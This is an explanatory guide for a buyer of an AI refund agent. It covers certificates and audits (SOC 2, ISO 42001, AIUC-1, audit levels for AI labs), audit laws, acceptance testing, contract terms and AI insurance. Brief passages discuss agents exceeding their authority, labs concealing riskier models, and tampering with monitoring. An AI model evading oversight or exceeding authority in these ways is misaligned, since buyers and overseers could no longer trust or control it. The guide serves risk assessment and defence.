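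A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's controls, the procedures and settings that protect its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period. *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a guide for buyers from the vendor Fini, says this period is typically six to twelve months.

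ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the roles, policies and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the system's documents and design, then examines how it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. It covers how a company manages its AI, so a company with an orderly process for assessing risks can still sell an agent that makes mistakes, such as misquoting return deadlines.

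AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines an audit of controls with tests of a particular AI agent. AIUC is a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents.

| Document | Subject | Time covered | What it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | The vendor's controls over its systems | Usually six to twelve past months | The vendor removed former employees' access on time | Whether the agent's refunds and replies are correct |
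| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's management of AI | Three years, with yearly checks | The vendor has a working process for assessing AI risks | Whether that process produced a good agent |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A named agent and the controls around it | One year, with tests every three months | Somebody outside the vendor tested this agent for forbidden use of tools | The retailer's own settings; later changes |
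| Audit of a frontier developer | The laboratory's practices and some of its models | From a few weeks to continuous | The laboratory ran the tests it reported | The vendor's harness; the retailer's payment system |

Buyers may soon see SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes. An officer who receives one should still read the two sets of results separately, because a good result for the vendor's security doesn't make up for a poor one for the agent.

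### Reading the scope, dates, exceptions and opinion

A certificate is often a single page, so the officer should ask for the report it is based on. SOC 2 reports are the easiest to start learning with because they have a regular structure.

The accountant's opinion is the most important part of a SOC 2 report. An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they did so with an exception, which usually follows the words "except for". An adverse opinion means that the controls did not meet the criteria, and a disclaimer means that the accountant could not get enough evidence to decide. A vendor can truthfully say that it "has a SOC 2 report" after receiving any of the four.

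The report's description of the system sets out its scope. If it describes the vendor's helpdesk software and the refund agent is a separate product, the report may contain nothing about the agent. Many reports also use the carve-out method, which excludes the vendor's suppliers, such as the laboratory that provides the model. The description also lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, which for the refund agent might include restricting its account in the payment system. If the retailer skips these, the vendor's controls may not be enough.

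Suppose the report covers July to December, the vendor added the refund tool in February, and the retailer launches in April. The accountant never tested the tool. Vendors sometimes write a bridge letter for such a gap, stating that nothing important has changed since the report, but no accountant has checked that statement.

The officer should also record which version of the criteria the auditor used, because the criteria can change. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is taking comments on changes to the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027. Two SOC 2 reports a couple of years apart may therefore not be comparable. AIUC revises its standard every quarter.

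Exceptions are cases where a control failed the accountant's test. They can appear in a report with an unqualified opinion, because the accountant may judge them too minor to change it. For instance, the accountant might check 25 employees who left the vendor and find that two kept their access for a month after leaving. The officer should ask whether either of them could have changed the refund agent's instructions.

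"No exceptions noted" is weaker evidence than it sounds when the sample is small. If an auditor finds no failures in 25 randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 11%, by the same calculation used for clean test runs.

### What AIUC-1 requires and tests

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. They appear in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Some requirements are for documents, such as a plan for compensating customers who lose substantial sums because of a hallucination. Others are for technical safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can read.

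Five requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, hallucinations, unauthorised use of tools and other risks defined for that agent. Another calls for a programme of simulated attacks, including prompt injection.

Accredited auditors examine the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. Sensiba sells these audits, so it has an interest in making them sound thorough. The officer would want to know how many of those prompts were distinct, and whether the attackers could adapt after the agent refused.

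AIUC illustrates its standard with an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show the auditor how the agent's tools check each request, what transaction limits apply, and what the tool-call log contains. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The report would record the findings, any fixes and the results of a retest, and the buyer would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This is close to what the retailer needs, and neither of the other two schemes requires it.

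Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, which the vendor can leave out. An agent could therefore hold the certificate without any approval step for large refunds. Flagging risky replies to a person and letting people intervene in real time are optional too. If the vendor cites its certificate as evidence of "human oversight of large refunds", the officer should check whether the audit included those controls.

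The wording of the testing requirements also sets no maximum failure rate. The requirements call for an outsider to evaluate the agent, so "AIUC-1 certified" is partly a claim that this evaluation took place. The failure rates would be in the test report, and the buyer should ask for them. AIUC-1 also requires a log of the agent's actions, but this may be the vendor's own log, so it cannot replace the payment system's record.

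The AIUC-1 standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows to submit, as cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor might certify a version that answers questions and sell the retailer one that also pays refunds. Zeltser recommends asking which model versions and tools the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly retest because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends looking closely at the safety and society requirements, because a vendor can satisfy some of them with documents alone.

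Even a certificate with a well-chosen scope covers only the vendor's side. AIUC told the Board that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured. It also listed changes that should lead to a new assessment, including those to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. If the vendor moved the refund agent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in mid-March, a certificate from January would still be formally valid, but the officer should ask for a new test.

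### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certified agents has a reason to write requirements that vendors can meet and to pass the vendors that apply.

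The concern is greater because AIUC tests safeguards that it helped to design. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology and then runs the tests, after which the auditor examines the evidence. People tend to overlook faults in their own work, a risk that accountants call a self-review threat. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but this does not change AIUC's role.

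AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents, so it has a strong reason to test them properly. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and ratings became inflated. The founders identify a real difference, since an insurer has to pay claims, whereas rating agencies didn't have to pay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

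The reply holds only where AIUC bears the loss. A vendor may take the certificate and buy no insurance, or buy it elsewhere. Even for insured agents, some failures produce no claims. A customer who accepts a wrong answer about a return deadline may lose $80 and never complain, so the insurer pays nothing.

Bearing losses also does not make a company good at judging risk. Before 2008, specialist insurers guaranteed mortgage bonds with their own money and still misjudged them badly. One of the largest, Ambac, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Having money at stake makes an insurer less likely to be deliberately lenient but does little to prevent honest mistakes, which matter more for a technology with such a short history of insurance claims.

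An independent tester would remove much of the conflict. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Board, said that firms should be free to use equivalent methods, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". The retailer can cheaply reduce its reliance on AIUC by having its own staff try to obtain forbidden refunds during the pilot. If they succeed where AIUC's testers did not, the certificate deserves less weight.

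### How deeply auditors examine a laboratory

None of the three schemes gives a buyer much evidence about the company that trained the model. Brundage and colleagues propose audits to provide that evidence and divide them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The proposal covers frontier developers, not agents like the one the retailer is buying. Two of its many authors work at AIUC.

| Level | Access and duration | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
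|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of a model and a few internal documents, for some weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial internals, extensive documents and staff interviews, for months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
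| AAL-3, high | Full internals and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

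The names of the assurance levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. "Limited assurance" also means something different here than it does in accounting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust.

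In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing assessments at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of that year if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They were unsure about the higher levels and suggested 2027 at the earliest. METR's recent work with Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as access to extensive internal data. But METR examined particular questions about risk, while an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's broader practices.

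The difference matters because an auditor can be right about one model but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it. A laboratory might show auditors its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally, or relax a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation helps with them as part of an agent. An officer who reads that "the laboratory has been audited" should ask which models the auditors examined and whether they confirmed that customers receive the same ones. Auditors confirm this at AAL-2 but not at AAL-1.

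A vendor's own audit will look different because of cost. A retailer that stands to lose at most $10,000 a month from forbidden refunds would not commission a $300,000 assessment, and can only hope to share the results of one that the laboratory paid for.

### New laws on audits

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with one section of the law, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

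According to DLA Piper, the auditor must report whether the developer complied, how it could improve its policies, and how good its internal controls are, including whether it gave senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to two state offices. The law gives neither office an explicit right to see the full report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Repeat violations of the Act can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

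On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on the auditors themselves. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A public registry would let the officer look up an auditor, but a listing does not show that the auditor did a particular job well.

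Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible and what effects it would have. In Congress, two legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under it, the federal government would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them. As of July 2026, the draft had no legal force.

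### Following a framework and being safe

An audit of the kind Illinois requires mainly checks a process claim. Suppose a laboratory's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a committee discuss the results before release. An auditor finds the test report and the meeting minutes and concludes that the laboratory complied. The auditor would reach the same conclusion if the test was too easy to detect the danger, or if the committee saw alarming results and approved the release anyway.

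A safety audit would have to judge whether the test could detect the danger, whether the limit for release was low enough, and whether the model was below that limit. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and accepted the conclusion but not the argument. A compliance audit could have confirmed only that Anthropic had assessed the risk and written up its reasoning.

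A compliance audit is still useful because it can reveal when a laboratory breaks its own rules under commercial pressure, which outsiders would otherwise rarely discover. The Illinois auditor's recommendations could also expose weak rules, even if nothing forces the developer to adopt them. But the developer writes the framework, and the audit is only as demanding as that framework. Because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, an audit requirement could discourage developers from committing to exact limits.

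### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits of some hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

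impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may be liable under other laws.

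For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools because people made the final decisions, a judgement the law largely leaves to employers. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. In the terms used for auditable claims, compliance is undecidable because there is no list of which employers use which tools.

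The same discretion may have skewed the published results. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide that the law did not cover them. A buyer who sees only published audits could easily overestimate how fair hiring software is.

City enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, and 75% did not reach the right place.

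Illinois should have less trouble identifying who is covered, because only a few companies train frontier models at that scale. But if state officials see only redacted reports and do not check any audits themselves, they could miss as much as the city department did. The comptroller found the additional cases by repeating the department's work, and a buyer can test an auditor the same way.

### Independence, competence and checks that nobody made

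All of these documents depend on an auditor who can recognise problems and is willing to report them. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, including for SOC 2 and AIUC-1. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may lose business to one that promises a quick result. The Journal of Accountancy reports warnings from accountants that the push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity.

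In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous publication, made unproven allegations that the compliance start-up Delve produced fake evidence for its customers and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved them without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes claims about both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard.

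According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had almost the same text, including the same grammatical errors. Auditors use templates, so some repetition is normal, but descriptions of hundreds of different companies should differ. Writing conclusions before a customer had described its business, as is also alleged, would be impossible to defend.

Cyber Matters also calls it close to miraculous that all 259 Type II reports listed no security incidents. How unlikely this is depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company independently had a 5% chance of one during the period, the chance of 259 clean reports would be about one in 600,000. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 7%. The clean reports alone would prove little, because many of a start-up's customers are small and young and may have few reportable incidents.

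IANS notes that companies may be liable if the certificates they relied on turn out to be flawed. A few checks would catch the crudest cases. The officer can contact the auditor directly to confirm that it issued the report, and look up the accounting firm's licence and its latest peer review, in which other accountants examine its work. They can also compare the description of the system with the product the retailer is buying. If the description would fit any software company, the auditor may not have looked closely at this particular company.

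An auditor's competence is harder for an outsider to check. An accountant who can match approvals with payments may not know how to attack a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, covers how their staff demonstrate knowledge and experience. Accreditation for one scheme does not automatically carry over to another. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises that three accreditation bodies have approved the company for ISO/IEC 42001. Those approvals are a good sign about BSI, but they do not cover its AIUC-1 audits, because only AIUC accredits auditors for that scheme.

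Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for auditors' independence as the stakes rise. At AAL-1, auditors would disclose their financial ties. At AAL-2, they would also have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and avoid depending on a few clients for income. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

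The retailer can't wait for such a body, but it can ask the vendor's auditor who paid for the audit, what other work the auditor does for the vendor or AIUC, and when the auditor last refused a client a clean report. The retailer can also ask who did the technical testing and whether those testers have found serious faults in similar agents.

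## Writing verified claims into a purchase contract

Certificates and test reports may help the retailer choose an agent, but they don't give it a remedy if the agent later fails. The brochure and questionnaire answers may not either, because commercial contracts often contain an entire agreement clause, under which the signed document replaces earlier statements. The retailer should therefore copy each claim it relies on into the contract, in the rewritten form, with the records and the decision rule. Contract law differs between countries, so a lawyer has to settle the final wording.

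### Legal tools for each kind of claim

Six tools cover most of what the retailer needs:

- A statement of fact, or representation, is about the past or present. If it was false and the buyer relied on it, the buyer may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages.
- A warranty is a promise that something is true or will stay true. A buyer who claims damages for a breach usually has to prove a loss.
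- A service level is a measured target with a fixed remedy, such as a credit against the next bill. The buyer only has to show that the vendor missed the target.
- An audit right lets the buyer, or somebody it appoints, inspect records.
- A duty to notify makes the vendor report certain events by a deadline.
- An indemnity is a promise to pay for specified losses, such as claims by customers.

| Kind of claim | Suitable tool | Term for the refund agent |
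|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Warranty, with a test before launch | The vendor's software can issue refunds only through the agent's own account in the payment system |
| Event | Statement of fact for past events, audit right for later ones | The vendor supplies its log of March refunds for comparison with the payment log |
| Rate | Service level | At most five misleading replies in a random monthly sample of 500 |
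| Process | Warranty and audit right | The vendor tests each release before customers receive it and supplies the dated report |
| Latent | Duty to notify and indemnity | The vendor passes on any evidence of deception it receives, and pays for forbidden refunds whatever their cause |

The vendor can't warrant the $200 limit, because the retailer's payment team controls that setting. But the vendor can promise that its software has no other way to move money.

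### Why a warranty of alignment is hard to enforce

A retailer that sues over a broken warranty normally has to prove the breach. If the contract promises that the agent "is aligned with the retailer's values", the retailer would have to show what the agent was pursuing, but its records show only what the agent did. The retailer would probably lose in court on a claim that an auditor would call undecidable. The judge might also dismiss the phrase as sales talk. The vendor would be promising something about a model that it can't inspect.

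Even the US government, with its great bargaining power, has retreated from such a promise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, included "unbiased AI principles" in drafts of its AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that several commenters objected and that the phrase has mostly disappeared. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. This is closer to a process claim, which a buyer could check by asking what the contractor did.

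An indemnity avoids the question of motive, because the retailer only has to show that a forbidden refund went out. The retailer should still ask for a general promise of reasonable care, which is vague but may cover a harm that nobody thought to list.

### The refund agent's acceptance schedule

An acceptance schedule lists the tests an agent must pass before the buyer has to accept it. Suppose the retailer holds the vendor to the brochure's statement that a person approves every refund above $50. The retailer lowers its approval threshold to $50, and the payment system keeps its separate $200 limit as a backstop.

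| Item | Test | Pass | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 limit | Before launch, an engineer requests refunds just above $200 without approval, by every route open to the agent | The payment system rejects all of them | No launch until somebody fixes the fault; rejection if the vendor's software had an undisclosed route |
| Approvals above $50 | The officer matches every such refund in the pilot with an approval | Each refund has an earlier approval for that order and amount | A repair and a new pilot; rejection if it happens again |
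| Misleading replies | Reviewers apply the agreed rubric to 500 random replies from the pilot | Five or fewer are misleading | Six to nine: a repair and one retest on a new sample. Ten or more: rejection |
| Log access | The retailer requests the full logs of 20 conversations, with model identifiers | All arrive within two business days | The retailer withholds the final payment; after launch, a credit of 2% of the monthly fee for each late log |

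A contract has to determine who pays even when an auditor finds a claim undecidable. The schedule should therefore count a missing record against whichever party had to keep it. It also needs a way to settle disagreements about what is misleading, such as a third reviewer whom both sides choose in advance.

### Choosing the pass mark

A strict pass mark rejects good agents and a lenient one accepts bad ones. If a fraction p of an agent's replies mislead customers, and the test allows up to c misleading replies in a random sample of n, then

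P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The table treats 0.5% as a good agent and 2% as a bad one. The last column assumes one reviewer who spends two minutes on each reply.

| Sample and pass mark | Good agent (0.5%) fails | Borderline agent (1%) passes | Bad agent (2%) passes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
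| 299 replies, none misleading | 78% | 5% | 0.2% | 10 hours |
| 500 replies, up to 5 | 4% | 62% | 7% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 replies, up to 9 | 3% | 46% | 0.5% | 33 hours |
| 2,700 replies, up to 18 | 9% | 4% | Under 0.1% | 90 hours |

The first test would establish the claim of "fewer than 1%", but a vendor with a good agent would be foolish to accept it, because the agent would fail it more than three times in four. The 500-reply test takes little review time and separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. It can't separate either from a borderline agent, so passing it does not establish the claim. The March sample, with two misleading replies in 500, would pass, but the claim would stay "addressed, not established" in the officer's ledger. The 2,700-reply test protects both the buyer and the vendor, but it takes one reviewer more than two weeks.

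The 500-reply test is probably enough for a launch with refund limits in place, and the single retest makes it fairer to the vendor. Even if the vendor repairs nothing, the schedule rejects a good agent about 0.2% of the time and accepts a bad one about 9% of the time. Allowing up to three full attempts would raise the bad agent's chance of passing to 18%. Careless reviewers would raise it more, to 30% on a single test if they notice only 70% of misleading replies, so the schedule should require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted mistakes.

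After launch, the retailer can repeat the test every month, but a good agent would fail at least one of twelve monthly tests about 40% of the time, so a vendor could fairly object to paying a credit for a single failure. If the credit requires two failures in a row, a good agent has about a 2% chance of triggering one during the year, while a bad agent has an 87% chance of failing both tests in any given pair of consecutive tests.

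If the agent costs $4,000 a month and the credit is 10%, the retailer receives $400, the value of two forbidden refunds. The contract should state that credits are not the only remedy and let the retailer end the contract after repeated failures.

### Changes that end reliance on a test

All these results describe the deployment as it was on the day of the test. The contract should list the changes after which the results can no longer be relied on, including changes the retailer makes itself.

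| Change | Results that lapse | Notice | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, including a new fallback model | Misleading replies; resistance to attacks | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | A new sample of replies and new attacks |
| New tool | The $200 limit; resistance to attacks | 30 days | Every route to a payment, and attacks that use the tool |
| Wider permission | The $200 limit; approvals | The retailer agrees first | Requests just above and below the new limit |
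| New instructions or refund policy | Misleading replies | Seven days, from whoever makes the change | Replies on the affected subjects |

The 30- and 15-day notice periods for models come from the final GSA clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old model during the notice period. The contractor must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. As Zava points out, that deadline runs from discovery, so the report may arrive after the change has caused harm.

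The clause is weaker when another company controls the model, as the laboratory does for the refund agent. The contractor must then pass on the laboratory's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. If a vendor forwarded such a notice after a week and took 30 days to adapt its software, the retailer would have 24 days to test. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on the same date, so a buyer should keep its test cases somewhere it controls.

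Notice is of little use if the retailer can't act on a bad result. The contract should let the retailer keep the old model while it is still available, or switch off the agent and stop paying.

### What public buyers require

American federal rules call for both testing and documents. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include ongoing testing and monitoring in AI contracts (Memorandum M-25-22). In December 2025, it told them to obtain documents such as model or system cards and acceptable use policies from suppliers of language models (Memorandum M-26-04).

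The GSA clause goes further by letting the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the means. For agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the models that handled each step, the sources consulted and human reviewers' access. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and it covers only what the system records. Zava suggests requesting one during the pilot to see what is missing.

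Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting online terms. The retailer needs a similar override rule, because otherwise an employee might undo the negotiated terms by clicking "accept" on the vendor's updated ones. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow.

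The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary. A full version for high-risk systems covers technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and audits, and there is a lighter version for other systems. Neither version covers acceptance, payment or liability, so a buyer has to write terms like those in the refund agent's schedule separately.

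British guidance requires less evidence. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives public buyers optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The answers only disclose AI use, so the buyer would still have to test the system.

### Who bears the loss

A vendor's standard terms usually leave most losses with the customer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) describes contracts that exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap the vendor's liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid or, sometimes, owes. A contract cannot exclude some liabilities, such as liability for death caused by negligence in certain countries.

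At $4,000 a month, a liability cap of one year's fees is $48,000, which covers 240 forbidden refunds of $200. If the cap counts only fees already paid, it is $4,000 after the first month and covers only 20 refunds, so it is lowest when the retailer has the least experience with the agent. It would be better for the contract to set a fixed amount and state that forbidden refunds count as direct losses.

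According to Reworked, a trade publication, the major AI providers disclaim any warranty of accuracy and typically cap damages at the previous twelve months' fees. A vendor that gave the retailer an unlimited indemnity could therefore recover only a small part of a large loss from its AI provider.

Some terms do more than cap the vendor's liability. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes a Docker agreement that disclaims liability for an agent's actions, even foreseeable ones, and requires the customer to defend Docker against claims by others. PromptArmor sells alerts about such terms, so it has an interest in finding alarming ones. PromptArmor also reports that Splunk accepts liability for defects in its AI features but leaves customers responsible for misconfiguration and inadequate human oversight.

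A similar division might suit the refund agent. The vendor would pay for faults in its software and for unannounced changes, and the retailer would pay for errors in its policy and payment settings. If an employee approves a bad refund that the agent proposed, the vendor may argue that the approval shifts the loss to the retailer. The contract could keep the vendor responsible when the agent's summary of the order was wrong.

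Banks have written terms for their customers' agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who deploys an agent on its systems responsible for the agent's errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must identify itself, and the bank can block it at any time. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). In November, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that all three banks had warned customers about liability for agents' mistakes.

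These terms do not cover agents that JPMorgan sells, and the bank has a reasonable case for refusing to insure software it neither chose nor tested. They would matter to the retailer if its agent used a bank's website to send refunds, because both the bank and the vendor could then refuse to cover a loss. American law has limited consumers' liability for many unauthorised transfers since 1978, but the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) considers it uncertain how that law applies to agents. A business also can't count on protection meant for consumers.

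JPMorgan Chase is more demanding when it is the buyer. Its 2026 letter to suppliers, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, says their systems should include record keeping and human oversight.

### Audit rights that a vendor might accept

Vendors have understandable reasons to refuse a broad right to inspect their systems. Their instructions and filters may be trade secrets, their logs contain other customers' data, and a separate audit for every customer would be expensive. They also can't grant access to a model that belongs to somebody else. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called it unworkable to pass the GSA clause's duties on to developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to use. These developers may have no contract with the vendor.

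GSA compromised on several points. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination. According to Will, the final version caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order but keeps GSA's right to suspend use of the model at any time.

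The retailer can concede more than GSA, because it can answer its most important questions from its own payment records. It could give up any right to inspect the model, and let an independent auditor read the vendor's confidential instructions and logs, reporting only the answers to agreed questions. The contract could allow a deeper inspection only after a serious loss. The retailer should insist on the logs of its own conversations, exact model identifiers and permission to attack its own deployment. If the vendor refuses these, the retailer can limit the agent to drafting refunds for staff to send.

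## What insurers ask and what their policies cover

When a contract caps the vendor's liability, the retailer has to bear any loss above the cap itself or insure against it. The retailer's existing policies may pay for some losses caused by AI only because their wording doesn't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. An insurer can remove this cover by adding an exclusion, which names AI losses the policy won't pay for. Affirmative cover is wording that explicitly includes certain AI losses.

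*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" as of March 2026, meaning that their policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. The report sets out a detailed plan for insuring agents, with contributors from insurers, universities and AI laboratories. Its lead author works for AIUC, which sells this insurance and would gain if the industry followed the plan.

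With silent cover, the insurer has not charged for the risk, and the retailer may learn only after a loss that the insurer reads the policy differently. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

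### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover a business against other people's claims for certain kinds of harm. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of the exclusions.

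| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a firm's products and completed work |

By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That headline overstates the underlying data, which are state filing records counted by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. It had counted 4,078 records by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing only allows an insurer to attach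 the form to policies, and one insurer filing in 49 states could account for 49 records. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

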